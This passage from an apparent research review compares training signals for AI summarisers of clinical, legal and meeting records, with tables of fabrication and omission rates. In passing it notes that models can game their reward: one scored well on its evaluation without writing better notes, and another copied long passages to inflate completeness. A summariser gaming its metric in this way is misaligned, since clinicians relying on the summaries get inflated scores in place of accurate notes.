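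| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, same collection | 15.6% | 10.1% |
| Claims missing from the note, same collection | 35.4% | 30.8% |
| Unsupported claims, ACI-Bench | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Claims missing from the note, ACI-Bench | 34.8% | 30.4% |

Omissions fell by between four and five percentage points in both collections. Precision improved less on the unfamiliar collection, so the reduction in omissions may carry over better to new records. Contradictions are counted as unsupported claims here, so the figures don't show whether contradictions themselves fell.

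The same evaluation method provided the reward and the test scores, and a model can learn to score well by that method without writing better notes. As a separate check, GPT-5 compared notes from before and after training. It found fewer hallucinations and fewer omissions after training, with omissions falling especially in the patient's history and the plan. It also preferred the trained model's notes for both completeness and brevity, so the model had not simply written more. On factuality, it preferred each set about equally often.

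For hospitals, the list is limited because it contained claims from the whole conversation without grading their importance. A list of required facts would target the important omissions. It would also provide a better reward than asking a judge whether anything is missing, since ordinary judges barely detect omissions.

*RASPER* (2026) rewards a summary of clinical notes for helping to predict what happens to the patient, so it doesn't need a list. This reward can reflect some omissions, because a summary without an important diagnosis should lead to worse predictions. But like the diagnostic ranking in *MED-OMIT*, the reward could undervalue the penicillin allergy.

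### Separate rewards for separate errors

A combined score doesn't show the model which part of a summary was wrong. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, addressed this in an early study of question answering. Human annotators marked irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information in answers by T5-large, a small model from before ChatGPT. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and combined them:

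total reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × completeness − a penalty for moving far from the original model

The relevance reward comes after each part of a sentence and the factuality reward after each sentence. The completeness reward comes only at the end, because an omission isn't certain until the answer is finished.

To see what each reward contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time. Higher is better for all three scores:

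| Rewards used | Factuality | Completeness | Relevance | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | 0.065 | 0.514 | 97 |
| All three | 0.825 | 0.266 | 0.516 | 102 |
| No factuality reward | 0.640 | −0.177 | 0.716 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 0.799 | 0.123 | 0.565 | 94 |
| No relevance reward | 0.771 | 0.742 | 0.249 | 179 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long passages from its sources and got an excellent completeness score, as a summarizer could by copying out the chart. Without the factuality reward, the model often answered without using its sources, so it invented more and left out more.

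These scores come from the reward models themselves, which were often wrong. The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, and the completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time. A reward model for overall quality agreed with human preferences only 57.2% of the time, which suggests that narrower questions give a more reliable signal. Human judges found answers from the model trained with separate rewards more complete than those from the model trained on overall preferences in 19.5% of cases, and less complete in 9.5%.

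A hospital using this design for summaries could give more weight to whichever error is worst in its own audits. However, "factual error" in this study covered both unverifiable and incorrect statements. Eight contradictions remained after detector-guided training, so a summarizer probably needs a separate reward for contradictions.

### Learning from clinicians' edits

Clinicians correct AI drafts every day, so their edits could provide a large, cheap supply of training data. Edits can capture any error the clinician notices, including an omission. If a doctor adds "Allergic to penicillin" to a draft summary, the draft and the edited version form a preference pair.

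Clinicians' edits pose the same difficulty as imitation, because clinicians also add facts that the model had no way of knowing. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied notes from 30,000 patient visits recorded by a commercial scribe, and estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. Most of the researchers work at Abridge, which sells AI scribes.

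The proposed remedy is to filter the edits before training. An LLM splits the changes to a note into single-purpose edits and classifies them. The method then reverses edits that lack support in the record or reflect one clinician's taste, such as a preference for bullet points. In the example, the penicillin allergy would stay because it is in the chart, but a heart scan that the doctor had seen elsewhere would be removed.

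Real edits are confidential, so the researchers tested the method on simulated ones. They had three small models draft summaries of 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the clinician's own summary in content and style. Training on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but increased unsupported content. Training on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the increase.

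Between 23% and 32% of the simulated edits added missing facts, so training on such edits should be able to reduce omissions. But the simulation made each draft match a complete reference, which a busy clinician won't do. In the pediatric trial, doctors corrected only 27% of wrongly expanded abbreviations. Training on those documents would treat the other 73% as approved text, and the filter would not help because it only examines what the clinician changed. A hospital that trains on edits should also check the unchanged sentences against the record.

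### Court judgments and meetings

Outside medicine, there is much less evidence by error type. *ReGal* (Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B to summarize Indian Supreme Court judgments. The reward depended mainly on how many words and phrases a summary shared with one written by legal experts. On 100 test judgments, the trained model scored 0.41 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, compared with 0.44 after imitation training alone and 0.47 without either kind of training.

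Reinforcement learning lowered the kind of score it was meant to raise, so the result is weak evidence about what a well-functioning legal reward could do. The researchers blame the reward model, among other things. They also used an old base model, and their 500-token output limit made good coverage difficult because the experts' summaries averaged 843 words.

They also report invented legal principles and citations in the trained model's output, but do not count them by type. Word overlap would be a poor signal for such errors, because a summary that reports an appeal as "allowed" instead of "dismissed" can share almost every word with the correct one.

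For meetings, *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes a team that trained BART, a small older model, with a reward that falls when named entities, such as people and organizations, don't match between the minutes and the transcript. This targets invented participants, but minutes that name everyone correctly but reverse the committee's decision would presumably still score well. Song and colleagues included meetings in their training and test data, but their main results pool meetings with the other collections.

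### Training on harm

No published study appears to have trained a summarizer of long records on errors weighted by potential harm and then counted each type of error. Studies of related tasks have done these steps separately.

*RadHiera* (2025) comes closest to a reward that accounts for both omissions and fabrications by severity. It trains a model to write radiology reports and compares the conditions in each report's conclusion with those in a reference. The reward depends on correct, missed and false findings, with larger weights for dangerous conditions such as a collapsed lung. But the list of conditions is fixed in advance, whereas a patient chart can contain almost anything.

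*G-CARL* (2026) trains a model to explain medical reports to patients. Its reward combines an F1 score for facts with a checklist for each case, in which clinically critical items carry more weight. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts the checklists with guidance from physicians. The same weighting could be adapted to lists of required facts, so that a penicillin allergy counts several times as much as the length of a nosebleed.

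*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) weights errors in image captions by severity, so an invented object can lower the reward more than an awkward phrase. In one version of the reward, a caption gets 1 if it has no errors and 0 if every difference the judge found is an error of maximum severity.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) sets penalties for a model that interviews patients: 2 points for a hallucination, 2 for a missed safety warning, 1.5 for a missed critical question, and 3 for potentially dangerous advice. Hallucinations and dangerous advice belong to one group, and only the most severe penalty in each group counts. This avoids penalizing the same failure twice, but it also means that a hallucination adds no penalty once the model has given dangerous advice. A summarizer trained this way would get little reward for fixing its second-worst error. Adding up the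 penalties for distinct errors would suit summaries better.

Any such reward depends on the weights given to errors, and clinicians disagree about how harmful different errors are. A mistake in the weights could do more damage in training than in an evaluation, because the model will make many lightly penalized errors to avoid one heavily penalized error. If an invented statement is penalized ten times as heavily as a missing fact, the safest policy is again to write very little.

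The table below shows how the main training signals affect the four types of error. "Combined" means the study counted fabrications and contradictions together, and "untested" means none of the studies above measured the effect. Where the table gives two numbers, the first was measured before training. For cleaned summaries, the first was measured after training on the uncleaned ones.

| Training signal | Fabrication | Omission | Contradiction with the record | Internal contradiction |
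|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries (Seethakantha and colleagues; omissions from Song and colleagues) | More: 21 → 50 | More: 41.7% → 50.4% | No clear change: 8 → 7 | Untested |
| Cleaned human summaries (Hegselmann and colleagues) | Fewer: 49 → 27 | No clear change: 3.77 → 3.73 per summary | No clear change: 3 → 4 | Untested |
| Pairs from detector-guided revision (Seethakantha and colleagues) | Fewer: 21 → 7 | Untested, though relevance ratings rose | No change: 8 → 8 | Untested |
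| Pairs chosen for faithfulness (Song and colleagues) | Fewer, combined: 13.6% → 5.8% | No clear change: 41.7% → 42.3% | Combined | Untested |
| Pairs chosen for completeness (Song and colleagues) | Slightly more, combined: 13.6% → 15.4% | Fewer: 41.7% → 36.0% | Combined | Untested |
| Pairs chosen for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness (Song and colleagues) | Fewer, combined: 13.6% → 6.9% | Fewer: 41.7% → 38.6% | Combined | Untested |
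| Reward for claim precision and recall (Jhaveri and colleagues) | Fewer, combined: 15.6% → 10.1% | Fewer: 35.4% → 30.8% | Combined | Untested |
| Separate reward for each error (Wu and colleagues) | Untested on summaries | Untested on summaries | Untested on summaries | Untested |
| All clinician edits, simulated (Jeong and colleagues) | More | Closer match with clinicians' summaries | Combined | Untested |
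| Filtered clinician edits, simulated (Jeong and colleagues) | Little change | Closer match with clinicians' summaries | Combined | Untested |
| Errors weighted by harm | Untested on long records | Untested on long records | Untested on long records | Untested |
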